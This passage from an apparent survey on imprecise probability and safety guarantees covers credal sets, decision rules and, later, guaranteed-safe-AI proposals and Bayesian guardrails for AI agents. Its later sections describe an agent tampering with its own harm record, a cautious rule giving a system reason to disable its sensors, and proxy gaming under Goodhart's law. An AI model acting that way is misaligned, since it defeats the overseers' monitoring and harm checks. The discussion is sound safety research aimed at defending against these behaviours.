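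| 95% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| 99% | 93.7% | 97.9% |

The credal set did much better, partly because its regions are wider. But at the 99 percent level, about 91 of the 4,336 test paths left the region, more than the roughly 43 that the stated probability allows. The test paths came from the same mix of driving styles as the training data, so a change of conditions cannot explain the excess. Either the true distribution was outside the set, or the approximations used to train the networks distorted the regions.

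In their other test, they trained networks to predict blood sugar for an artificial pancreas using simulated patients who never ate, then tested the controller on patients who had meals. With networks that differed only in their random seeds, the credal set reduced the time spent at dangerous blood sugar levels by 2.3 to 5.2 percent relative to the averaged networks. With different network designs, that time fell by 0.5 percent, rose by 3.8 percent and fell by 4.4 percent at the three probability levels. None of the networks had learned about meals, so the set could help only by making the controller more cautious in general. Similarly, programs written by separate teams failed together because they had the same blind spots.

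### Extrapolating beyond the data

*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) addresses inputs unlike the training data. The method measures an input's distance from the training data and fits a curve for how prediction errors grow with that distance. It then puts a Wasserstein ball of the corresponding size around the model's prediction and reports the resulting p-box. Outside the range of the training data, it uses the upper edge of the fitted errors instead of the middle.

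They tested it on eight standard data sets, using distance to separate the training cases from the held-out ones. The table shows four of the data sets. One comparison method is a network that predicts a mean and a variance, and the other mixes predictions from a Bayesian network. Width is relative to the range that holds the middle 90 percent of all responses in the data.

| Held-out cases | Coverage, mean and variance | Coverage, Bayesian mixture | Coverage, p-box | Width of p-box |
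|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 46% | 89% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Boston housing | 15% | 94% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Concrete | 62% | 99% | 100% | 13 |
| Naval propulsion | 50% | 100% | 100% | 242 |

The p-boxes covered every held-out case in all eight data sets, but their width makes this less impressive. A fixed interval with a width of 1 would cover 90 percent of the responses in a data set regardless of the inputs, and every p-box here is wider than that. For naval propulsion, the p-boxes were 235 wide even for cases similar to the training data, so extrapolation wasn't the main cause of their width. The method correctly widens its bounds as inputs become less like the training data, but far from that data the bounds still depend on the fitted curve continuing to hold.

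### Finding a set that fits the guarantee

An analyst can also work in reverse and look for the conditions under which a system is safe. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2023) do this in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* for controllers that can run in a simulator. They look for a performance level and a family of distributions over starting conditions such that the system reaches that level with probability at least 1 − 1/λ under every distribution in the family.

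They train several networks to predict performance from the starting condition, and treat the highest and lowest predictions as bounds. A verification tool finds the starting condition where the networks disagree most. The researchers run the simulator around that point, retrain the networks and repeat. Finally, they use the tool to find the lowest predicted performance in the explored regions, and subtract an allowance proportional to λ from it, so raising the guarantee from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the allowance by ten.

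Each distribution in the family combines a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored regions with a fraction α of any other distribution. This fraction limits how strong a guarantee can be. If α is 10 percent and one starting condition always leads to failure, some distribution in the family gives that condition a probability of 10 percent, so no guarantee above 90 percent can hold for the whole family.

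In ten simulated control tasks, Dutta and colleagues found the approach more robust to changed conditions than standard conformal prediction. An operator gets a description of the conditions the guarantee covers and can compare them with those in service. The family varies the starting conditions but relies on the simulator for everything that follows, so an error in the simulated physics would affect every run.

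### What the guarantee is worth if the set may be wrong

Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments also applies to a doubtful set. If the set misses the truth with probability at most β, and otherwise limits the probability of harm to u, the total probability of harm is at most

u + β(1 − u).

With u = 0.001 and a 95 percent conformal set, the stated risk is about 5.1 percent, nearly all of it from the chance that the set misses the truth. To keep the total risk within 0.001, an engineer might allow half of it for misses, so that β = 0.0005. Conformal prediction would then need at least 1/β − 1 = 1,999 calibration cases to give a non-vacuous set. At 100 labels per case, that would take about 200,000 labels.

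For a system that runs for a long time, it matters whether the doubt concerns something fixed. If a range for a satellite's mass misses the true mass, it was wrong from the start, and the probability of that error doesn't grow with time. But a changing environment can leave the set at any step. If the model fails with probability at most e at each step, given that it has held so far, the guarantee survives n steps with probability at least

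(1 − e)ⁿ.

| Chance of model failure per step, e | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a model fails on average once in 10,000 steps, the guarantee has only a 37 percent chance of still applying after 10,000 steps. The system may remain safe after the model fails, but the proof no longer covers it. The failure rate e also needs evidence. As with the reactor shutdown system, supporting a rate of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 steps without a failure, and here someone must also be able to tell when the model has failed.

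### Checks during operation

A monitor can refute a set by finding data that would be very unlikely under all of its members. Suppose every distribution in the set gives failure a probability of at most 1 percent at each step, whatever has happened before. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 5 after each failure and by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after each success. Under every distribution in the set, the expected score never rises from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, an operator who rejects the set if the score ever reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of rejecting a set that contains the truth, however long the monitor runs.

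If the true failure rate is 5 percent, the alarm typically comes after about 110 steps, by which point five or six failures have occurred. That delay is acceptable for minor faults, but the alarm is useless if a single failure would be catastrophic. Operators can instead monitor near misses, sensor readings or the system's inputs, if the change they fear would show up there.

Disagreement among neural networks is an unreliable sign that new data differ from the training data. In the image tests of *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, the networks' disagreement about photographs rose from 0.145 to 0.176 as the researchers added more random noise. For handwritten digits, it fell from 0.196 to 0.121 as they rescaled the images more severely, even though this made the digits less like the training data.

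Passing such checks doesn't confirm that the set contains the truth. A new hazard that occurs on average once in 10,000 steps has about a 90 percent chance of not occurring in the first 1,000. Two distributions can assign the same probabilities to everything up to now and different probabilities to what happens next, so no record of past steps can distinguish them. Larger sets are harder to refute because more data are compatible with at least one member, and no data could refute the set of all distributions.

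An alarm protects people only if the operator has a safe fallback. Once the data have refuted the set, every bound computed from it is no longer justified, including any bound on the risk of shutting down. The fallback therefore needs a safety case that does not rely on that set.

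## How cautious do the bounds make decisions?

Decisions based on a worst-case bound are usually more cautious than the true risk warrants. Some of this caution comes from loose calculation or from allowing for circumstances that cannot occur together, and analysts can remove it. The rest comes from ignorance, which only new evidence can reduce. Caution also depends on the decision rule, since one rule may forbid an action that another permits for the same set of distributions. In two recent simulations, a tuned rule cut the worst losses by about a third in one and prevented every crash in the other, but reduced average performance by between a fifth and a third.

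### Three sources of conservatism

Conservatism is the gap between the stated upper bound on risk and the true risk, and the performance lost because of that gap. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) note in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Some use the size of the set of probability distributions, and others use the worst-case loss of the best decision. Size can be misleading, because adding mixtures of the distributions already in a set enlarges the set without changing its bound.

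We can use the storm example to separate the sources. Suppose the true probability of failure is 0.004. Suppose engineers also learn that places with frequent storms have milder ones, so the chance of a storm times the chance of failure in a storm is at most 0.006.

| Calculation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on the original ranges | 0.01099 |
| Exact worst case over the original ranges | 0.01095 |
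| Exact worst case without frequent, severe storms | 0.00697 |
| True value | 0.004 |

The small gap between the top two rows comes from loose computation. Interval arithmetic combines a 5 percent chance of a storm with a 99 percent chance of calm weather, although the two probabilities must sum to one. More computing or a better method can close this gap. The gap is sometimes much larger. In the infection example, the relaxed bound was 0.07 and the exact one was 0.05.

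The fall from 0.01095 to 0.00697 comes from excluding implausible combinations, which knowledge of structure makes possible. In the matrix example from robust control, such knowledge raised the tolerated error tenfold. Tsang and Shehadeh point out that the worst distributions in many popular ambiguity sets put all their probability on a few points, while real quantities rarely have such distributions. They list several remedies, such as requiring the distributions to have a certain shape or belong to a specific family. Each remedy adds an assumption that could exclude the true distribution if it is false.

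The remaining gap, from 0.00697 to 0.004, reflects what the engineers don't know. Better mathematics cannot close it, because their evidence is compatible with the higher figure. Similarly, poor tracking data caused much of the extra work in NASA's study of cautious manoeuvre rules.

### Four decision rules on one example

In the coin example from Troffaes, the probability of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and someone must choose one of six options.

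| Option | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Maximin, interval dominance, maximality |
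| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

- Maximin selects option 5, the sure payment.
- Interval dominance discards an option if its highest expected gain is below another option's lowest. Option 4 goes, because 2.30 is less than the certain 2.35.
- Maximality discards an option if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. Option 1 beats option 6 by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is still 0.02 when p is 0.70. Interval dominance misses this because it compares the best case of one option with the worst case of the other.
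- E-admissibility keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution. Option 2 is best when p is below 0.4, option 3 when it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 above that. Option 5 is never best.

Maximin usually selects a single option, even if p could be anything from 0 to 1. The other three rules can permit several options, and the decision-maker then needs another way to choose among them. Narrowing the set of distributions can rule out more options under these three rules but never add any.

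The disagreement over option 5 disappears if the person may choose at random. Taking option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected gain of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Maximality then discards option 5, and maximin selects the random choice instead.

None of the three permissive rules (interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility) enforces a safety limit. In the storm example, going ahead with the mission is worth between −0.095 and 0.85, and cancelling is worth 0. All three rules allow either action, while maximin requires cancelling. An operator who prefers a permissive rule should therefore first discard every action whose upper probability of harm exceeds the limit.

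The rules also differ in how much computation they need. With six options, interval dominance requires 12 lower or upper expectations, maximality requires 30, and E-admissibility requires six slightly larger linear programs. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter, since it never removes an option that the other two would keep.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, apply interval dominance to language models. They fine-tuned several small add-ons for one fixed model, and each add-on gives its own probability for every answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers it has not ruled out. On multiple-choice tests it committed on 73 to 91 percent of questions and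 was right on 89 to 98 percent of those. When they corrupted the accompanying text, the share of questions it committed on fell from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent.

The system therefore became more cautious when the evidence was bad, but it still committed about two-thirds of the time. Manchingal and colleagues stress that the rule has no threshold to tune. But the designer still sets the level of caution by choosing how many add-ons to train and how much they differ, because adding more can widen the intervals but never narrow them.

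### Elga's argument for single probabilities

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational agent never uses a range of probabilities. The argument rests on two bets about a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow."

- Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise.

The agent knows that it will be offered bet A and then immediately bet B. It cares only about money and learns nothing between the two offers. Accepting both bets wins 5 whatever happens, so refusing both is a mistake.

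An agent with a single probability p for H never refuses both bets. It values bet A at 15 − 25p and bet B at 25p − 10, so it accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4. At least one of these always holds. If the agent's probability for H instead spans 0.1 to 0.9 (Elga's example uses 0.1 to 0.8), the lowest expected value of each bet is −7.5, at p = 0.9 for A and p = 0.1 for B. An agent that applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both and gives up the guaranteed gain of 5 from accepting both.

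Elga considers several ways to repair the theory and rejects them all.

- The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of the range. It would then have an exact price for every bet, although the reason for using a range was that the evidence did not support an exact number.
- Refusing bet A could narrow the agent's range to 0.6 and above, so that it accepts bet B. But refusing a bet is no evidence about rain.
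- The agent could plan to accept B if it refuses A, or treat refusing both as an irrational sequence. But once A is gone, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences as if A had never been offered, and the agent cares only about those consequences.

Levi, whose theory permits refusing both bets, accepted that result. A stronger reply is that an agent using maximin can look ahead. If it has already accepted A, accepting B guarantees 5, while refusing B leaves a worst case of −7.5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing A leads to 0, so the agent accepts both bets. Comparing whole plans gives the same answer.

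| Plan | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept A only | −7.5 | 12.5 |
| Accept B only | −7.5 | 12.5 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 |

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and several other philosophers replied in this way. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes the original argument, but points out that this rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

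The two coins from the discussion of dilation, one fair and one of unknown bias, show how this happens. A bet wins 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.5 whatever the bias. Once the agent has seen the fair coin, the worst expected value is −1, so an agent using maximin refuses the bet. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.5 not to look. This is a serious defect in a safety system because it gives the system a reason to switch off its own sensors. If the agent can commit in advance to taking the bet whatever the fair coin shows, it keeps the 0.5 and has no reason to avoid looking.

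Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that looking ahead requires the agent to predict its own choices. People with imprecise probabilities often decide on a whim. Someone unsure whether it will rain on a distant date might now pay 45 cents for a chance of a dollar and refuse the same bet five minutes later. Mahtani thinks the appeals to plans and sequences fit such people better, if defenders of those appeals can answer Elga's objections. Mahtani's objection is weaker for an automated system that follows a fixed rule, because its designers can calculate what it will do next.

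If the bets arrive without warning, the maximin agent cannot look ahead, so it refuses both. It misses a certain gain but loses nothing. An agent with a single probability of 0.7 accepts only bet B, and if the real chance of H is 0.1, its expected loss is 7.5. For a safety guarantee, risking a loss from a wrong probability is usually worse than missing a gain. Elga's argument is therefore a good reason to evaluate plans as a whole, but it gives little support for replacing a set of probabilities with a single one.

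### Sets too wide to learn

Critics also object that an agent with a vacuous set can never learn. This is true of a set that contains every prior, because some of those priors assign probability 1 to a single hypothesis.

Removing the priors that express certainty does not solve the problem. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests. Under a prior equivalent to a million imaginary tests, nearly all of them failures, the probability of failure is still 0.997 after those passes, and the set may contain even stronger priors.

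The remedy is to limit how strong a prior may be. If every prior is worth s imaginary tests, with any mix of passes and failures, the upper probability of failure after n passes is

s / (n + s).

Before any tests, the upper probability that the next test fails is 1. After 3,000 passes, it is 0.00067 if the prior strength s is 2 and 0.0033 if s is 10. An analyst can therefore start with a vacuous interval for the next test and still learn, but only by excluding very strong priors through the choice of s, which the tests do not determine.

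An agent that cannot narrow its set stays cautious even in a safe world, as the infra-Bayesian agent did in the trap-bandit experiment.

### Interpolating between a trusted distribution and the worst case

Tsang and Shehadeh study a compromise in which the decision maker minimizes

(1 − θ) × (expected cost under the data) + θ × (worst expected cost over the set).

With θ = 0 the decision maker trusts the data completely, and with θ = 1 the method is ordinary distributionally robust optimization. It applies to the earlier example of a barrier against an uncertain load if a normal distribution replaces the data and the set contains all distributions with the same mean and variance.

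| θ | Barrier height | Expected cost if the load is normal | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 3.46 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 9.95 |

Setting θ to one half gives about three-quarters of the possible reduction in the worst expected cost, for about a third of the extra cost under a normal load. Full caution is poor value here, because the last quarter of that reduction adds about twice as much normal-load cost as the first three-quarters.

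Tsang and Shehadeh prove that the minimized cost rises fastest when θ is small. In this example it is 2.67 at θ = 0, 7.0 at one half and 9.95 at 1, so an analyst who wants a cost midway between the extremes needs a θ below one half. They also prove that if θ shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the decision converges to the best one for the true distribution. This convergence holds even for a mean-and-variance set, which never shrinks to a single distribution, but it assumes that the data come from the conditions the system will face.

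The compromise weakens the guarantee. Some loads with the same mean and variance would raise the expected cost to 10.5, so 7.0 is not an upper bound. An engineer can use θ to choose the barrier, but should report 10.5 as the bound on its expected cost.

### Separating dangerous outcomes from doubtful models

A decision maker may be cautious because a known risk is severe or because the risk itself is poorly known. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) controls these two kinds of caution with separate settings, τ and α. The agent judges an action by its average loss over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, so lowering τ gives rare, severe losses more weight. The credal set contains the distributions that give the observed data at least α times the probability that the best-fitting distribution gives them, so lowering α enlarges the set.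 With both settings at 1, the agent minimizes ordinary expected loss under the best-fitting distribution.

The method was tested on simulated patients who were healthy, had flu or had sepsis. The agent could send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty was 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis and 8 for admitting a healthy one. The training data contained only six patients with an unusual form of sepsis, when about 120 would be expected from its true frequency.

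| Approach | Average cost in the worst cases | Average cost overall |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting model, expected cost | 10.2 | 1.63 |
| Credal set, worst outcomes | 6.7 | 1.97 |
| Admit everyone to intensive care | 8 | 5.8 |

The 5.8 follows from the study's costs and patient numbers. The credal method reduced the worst-case average cost by about a third and raised the overall average cost by about a fifth. Admitting everyone is worse on both measures, so the most cautious-looking policy is not the safest. Two simpler versions, one using only the best-fitting model and the other a set built from ten networks, came close to admitting everyone, and their overall average cost was about three times that of the full method.

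With 30 unusual sepsis cases in the training data instead of six, the best-fitting model's worst-case average fell to 7.4, compared with 6.5 for the credal method. The advantage of using the credal set therefore shrank with more data on these cases. In tests on medical images, the researchers lowered α towards zero until the set contained every distribution. The method then gave every label equal probability for every image, which limited the worst losses but made the average loss much higher.

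In their other simulation, a car had to reach a goal. A short road crossed three hazardous cells, each with a 10 percent chance of a crash. It had an average reward of 20.4 but led to a crash on 27 percent of drives. A longer detour had no crashes and a reward of 14. Each agent planned its route from past data, which included 1 to 50 observations of each hazardous cell.

An agent that maximized expected reward under the best-fitting model kept driving into the hazard. An agent that focused on the worst outcomes under the same model also drove into it while the data contained no crashes, because it then estimated the risk as zero. An agent that was cautious about both the outcomes and the model always took the detour and never crashed, but it gave up 6.4 units of reward, or 31 percent of the short road's reward.

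Each setting was needed at a different stage. After one observation without a crash, the upper probability of a crash in a hazardous cell was 0.85, so the credal set kept the agent away. Once the data had established the true rate, a plain maximin agent would have taken the short road, because 20.4 is more than 14. Attention to the worst outcomes kept the car on the detour. Some of its caution may also have come from the planner minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss itself.

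### When refusing to act is safe

Cautious rules often recommend cancelling, waiting or asking for help, but each of these actions has its own range of consequences. In the storm example, the maximin rule recommended cancelling the mission because cancelling had a value of exactly 0. If cancelling left a crew without supplies, with a guaranteed loss of 0.2, the rule would recommend launching, since the lower bound for launching, −0.095, is better than −0.2. Similarly, a language model that returns several possible answers avoids an error only if someone can tell which is right before a decision is due.

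The detour was a good fallback in the driving simulation because the data covered it well. Each of its ordinary cells had 1,000 observations without a crash, which limited the worst-case chance of a crash over the whole detour to 4.6 percent. With only 100 observations per cell, that limit would be 38 percent. If the agent also knew the exact risk of the hazardous cells, the worst-case chance of a crash on the short road would be 32 percent. An agent that minimized the worst-case chance of a crash would then take the short road, even though the detour is perfectly safe.

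## Can such bounds support guarantees for advanced AI agents?

Worst-case bounds can already support guarantees about well-defined parts of an AI system, such as the software it writes. A guarantee for a general-purpose agent in the open world also requires a set of world models that covers what the agent might encounter, a usable definition of harm, and a calculation that a capable agent cannot exploit. Researchers have proposed ways to meet each requirement. The clearest mathematical result so far, a Bayesian bound on the probability of harm, assumes that the true theory of the world is among those considered.

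### Guaranteed safe AI

The broadest proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing is not enough for highly capable systems, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change after release. Their alternative has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
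- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The AI system itself can be an uninterpretable neural network, since the guarantee comes from checking its behaviour against the model.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. An ordinary probabilistic model returns a set with one member, but the definition also allows credal sets. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximate these effects where feasible. This requirement corresponds to the robust guarantee's premise that the set contains the true distribution.

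Human behaviour is one reason to use larger sets. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest that the world model could instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier should check the specification against all of them.

Suppose a household robot must keep the chance of a collision below 0.001 each time it passes someone. If the person steps into its path, the chance is 0.02 at full speed and 0.0005 at low speed. Otherwise it is practically zero. A model in which people step out 1 percent of the time gives 0.0002 at full speed, which meets the limit. If the set of models allows any behaviour, the upper probability at full speed is 0.02, which exceeds the limit. At low speed the robot meets the limit however people behave, so the designer gets a guarantee without having to predict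 their behaviour, but the robot is slower.

A verifier that works out the worst case one step at a time treats these sets as rectangular. The result can be too cautious, as in the earlier drone example, where the calculation allowed a headwind in both directions. The designer can avoid this by including the wind direction in the state.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme to develop this approach. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits. Frontier models would help write the world model and search for proofs. Human experts would audit the world model, and a simple, formally verified program would check the proofs.

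In the thesis, Dalrymple called for one mathematical framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, arguing that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one. Dalrymple proposed starting with a convex set of subprobability distributions, whose probabilities may sum to less than one to allow for processes that never finish. Computer scientists and infra-Bayesian researchers had independently arrived at much the same structure.

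One difficulty was that the result of combining two unknowns could depend on their order. Participants in the programme's first workshop asked whether naming the unknowns would help. Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language similarly names its Knightian coins.

The programme changed direction in November 2025 because frontier models were improving faster than expected. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the capabilities a planned machine learning project was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA cancelled the project and widened its work on tools for modelling and proof, with a formally verified firewall as the leading idea for a demonstration. It later dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes, as in an energy grid. The programme now funds eight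 cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

The current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), is by Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. Ammann keeps the aim of a framework for both kinds of uncertainty but starts with cybersecurity. Imprecise probabilistic models come after deterministic and ordinary probabilistic ones. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

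Starting with software avoids most of the difficulties of imprecise probability. A proof that a program never leaks a key on any permitted input holds under every distribution over those inputs, just as a proof that every plant in a set is stable holds under every distribution over that set. Neither proof requires choosing a credal set, so success with software would be weak evidence that credal sets can support a guarantee for a power grid or a household robot.

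AI may also greatly reduce the effort of writing software proofs. Ammann points out that formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Writing such proofs has scaled poorly to larger systems, but Ammann expects AI tools to change that.

If proofs became easier to produce, the main difficulty would shift to the world model and the specification. Ammann expects these to be the main things people have to trust, and plans tools that show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the storm example, even a flawless proof that the probability of failure is at most 0.011 assumes that the chance of a storm is at most 0.05. If the chance of a storm were really 0.1, the probability of failure could be 0.021.

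### The highest risk among plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound that a guardrail could use to allow or reject each action as it arises. The system starts with a prior over a finite or countably infinite collection of theories and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each theory is a complete probabilistic account of everything the system will observe, and also gives a probability of harm for each action in each situation.

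The theories are like a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of risk cannot be lower than the right one. Since some theories fit the data far better than others, the method first removes the implausible ones.

1. Rank the theories by posterior weight, highest first.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
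3. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives to the action.

Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If w is positive and α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the maximum over the remaining theories of P(harm | theory),

at every time step and for every action.

The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. This number starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises when the true theory generates the data. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight always stays above δw, and therefore above α, which keeps the theory on the list.

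Suppose there are three theories with equal prior weights, and the data have given them these posterior weights.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 |

With α = 0.1, only A remains, and the bound is 0.001. With α = 0.05, B remains too, and the bound is 0.02. With α = 0.01, all three theories remain, and the bound is 0.6. Each theory has a prior weight of one third, so 95 percent confidence requires α to be below 0.017, and only the last bound meets that condition. The ordinary Bayesian average is 0.0145, which is higher than the bound for α = 0.1 because it still gives some weight to the theories that the cut-off removed.

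The guarantee covers all time steps at once, so it doesn't weaken as the system runs. It also holds in a changing environment if the true theory describes the change. But the designer has to choose α without knowing w, the true theory's prior weight. If w is one in a billion, 95 percent confidence requires an α below 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the list may then include many far-fetched theories that predict harm. If the true theory was left out, w is zero and no α is small enough, so the bound only protects against uncertainty among the theories that were included.

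Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, theory C in the example. This bound is certain to hold once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

The main bound would be difficult to compute in practice. Working out which theories remain is much harder than approximating the posterior, and the guardrail would have to search the remaining theories for the highest risk before each action. An incomplete search could understate that risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do much of this work in advance, and list the effect of the networks' errors as an open problem.

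### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but a hidden list determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely.

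The bandit is designed so that safety and reward conflict. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so pulling an arm with that average causes an explosion half the time. To keep the chance of an explosion at or below 10 percent, an arm's average reward must be at least 1.28 below the threshold.

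Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and setting. The guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of exploding was above a limit. An episode ended early if the guardrail blocked every arm.

The results depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so deaths and rewards were both low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with more deaths and lower reward, and sometimes the reverse.

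Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, many deaths occurred when the risk limit for each action was 10 percent. If every action carried exactly that risk, 93 percent of episodes would end in an explosion.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proposition guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. In the experiment, for larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true risk far more often than the proposition guarantees. But this average was misleading because the overestimates came mostly from safer arms. For arms with a true 50 percent chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

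The true hidden list was always among the 1,024 candidates, so this experiment, like the trap-bandit one, never put the agent in a world outside its hypotheses. The results show how much performance the agent loses by being cautious, but they do not test whether caution protects against misspecification.

### Theories that cover only part of the world

A complete theory of the world is too large to write down, let alone give a known prior weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore list bounds based on partial explanations as an open problem. Burgess and Cohen's undated poster, *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, takes up this idea with models that need not predict every observation. A weather model, for instance, makes a prediction only when the next observation concerns the weather.

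They report a proof that if the collection contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate at the times when that model is active. A bound on harm also holds at those times with probability at least 1 − δ. They have not yet proved that the bound approaches the true risk as data accumulate.

This requires much less than a correct theory of everything, and it would let engineers check and reuse models separately. (Infra-Bayesian hypotheses relax the requirement in another way, by leaving some probabilities unspecified.) But the bound does not apply if a new kind of hazard appears when no accurate model is active.

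### Can anyone define harm?

A guarantee that an agent meets the wrong specification may be worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can specify a proxy that is easier to measure, but an agent that strongly optimizes the proxy may satisfy it and still cause harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

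Their most convincing reply is that many useful specifications are narrow. For example, proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens does not require a general theory of harm. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) supports this distinction between narrow and general specifications for language models, arguing that guardrails can enforce some policies on outputs exactly, but that no guardrail can be perfect for every policy. For the remaining policies, a guardrail may still be accurate enough to be useful.

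Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety require formalizing what a system should do, and that AI can help by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. But the difficulty remains even if other approaches share it, and a false sense of certainty is a particular danger for an approach that offers a numerical bound.

When the meaning of harm is uncertain, using a set of theories can be safer than averaging over them. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. The harm signal means that harm occurred under one theory, and that the recording system registered harm under another. As long as the record is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can distinguish them. If the record becomes inaccurate, the data favour the second theory because they come from the record.

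With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to remain on the list until the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. This protection works only if someone has included a suitable definition of harm among the theories.

### Can a set cover an open world?

Critics may also doubt that anyone can model an open world well enough to get a useful bound. The household robot avoided this problem because slowing down limited the danger however people behaved. An agent that writes messages, runs programs and spends money has no such simple physical limit.

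Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. Their example is the earlier formula for a model that may fail at each step. Including this uncertainty makes the stated guarantee more accurate, but the guarantee may then be too weak to justify using the system.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a system can carry out a plan using a model that is accurate only along that plan's path, whereas a verifier has to bound every way the plan might cause harm. Dangerous agents would therefore show that some accurate predictions are possible, but not that a world model complete enough for verification is possible.

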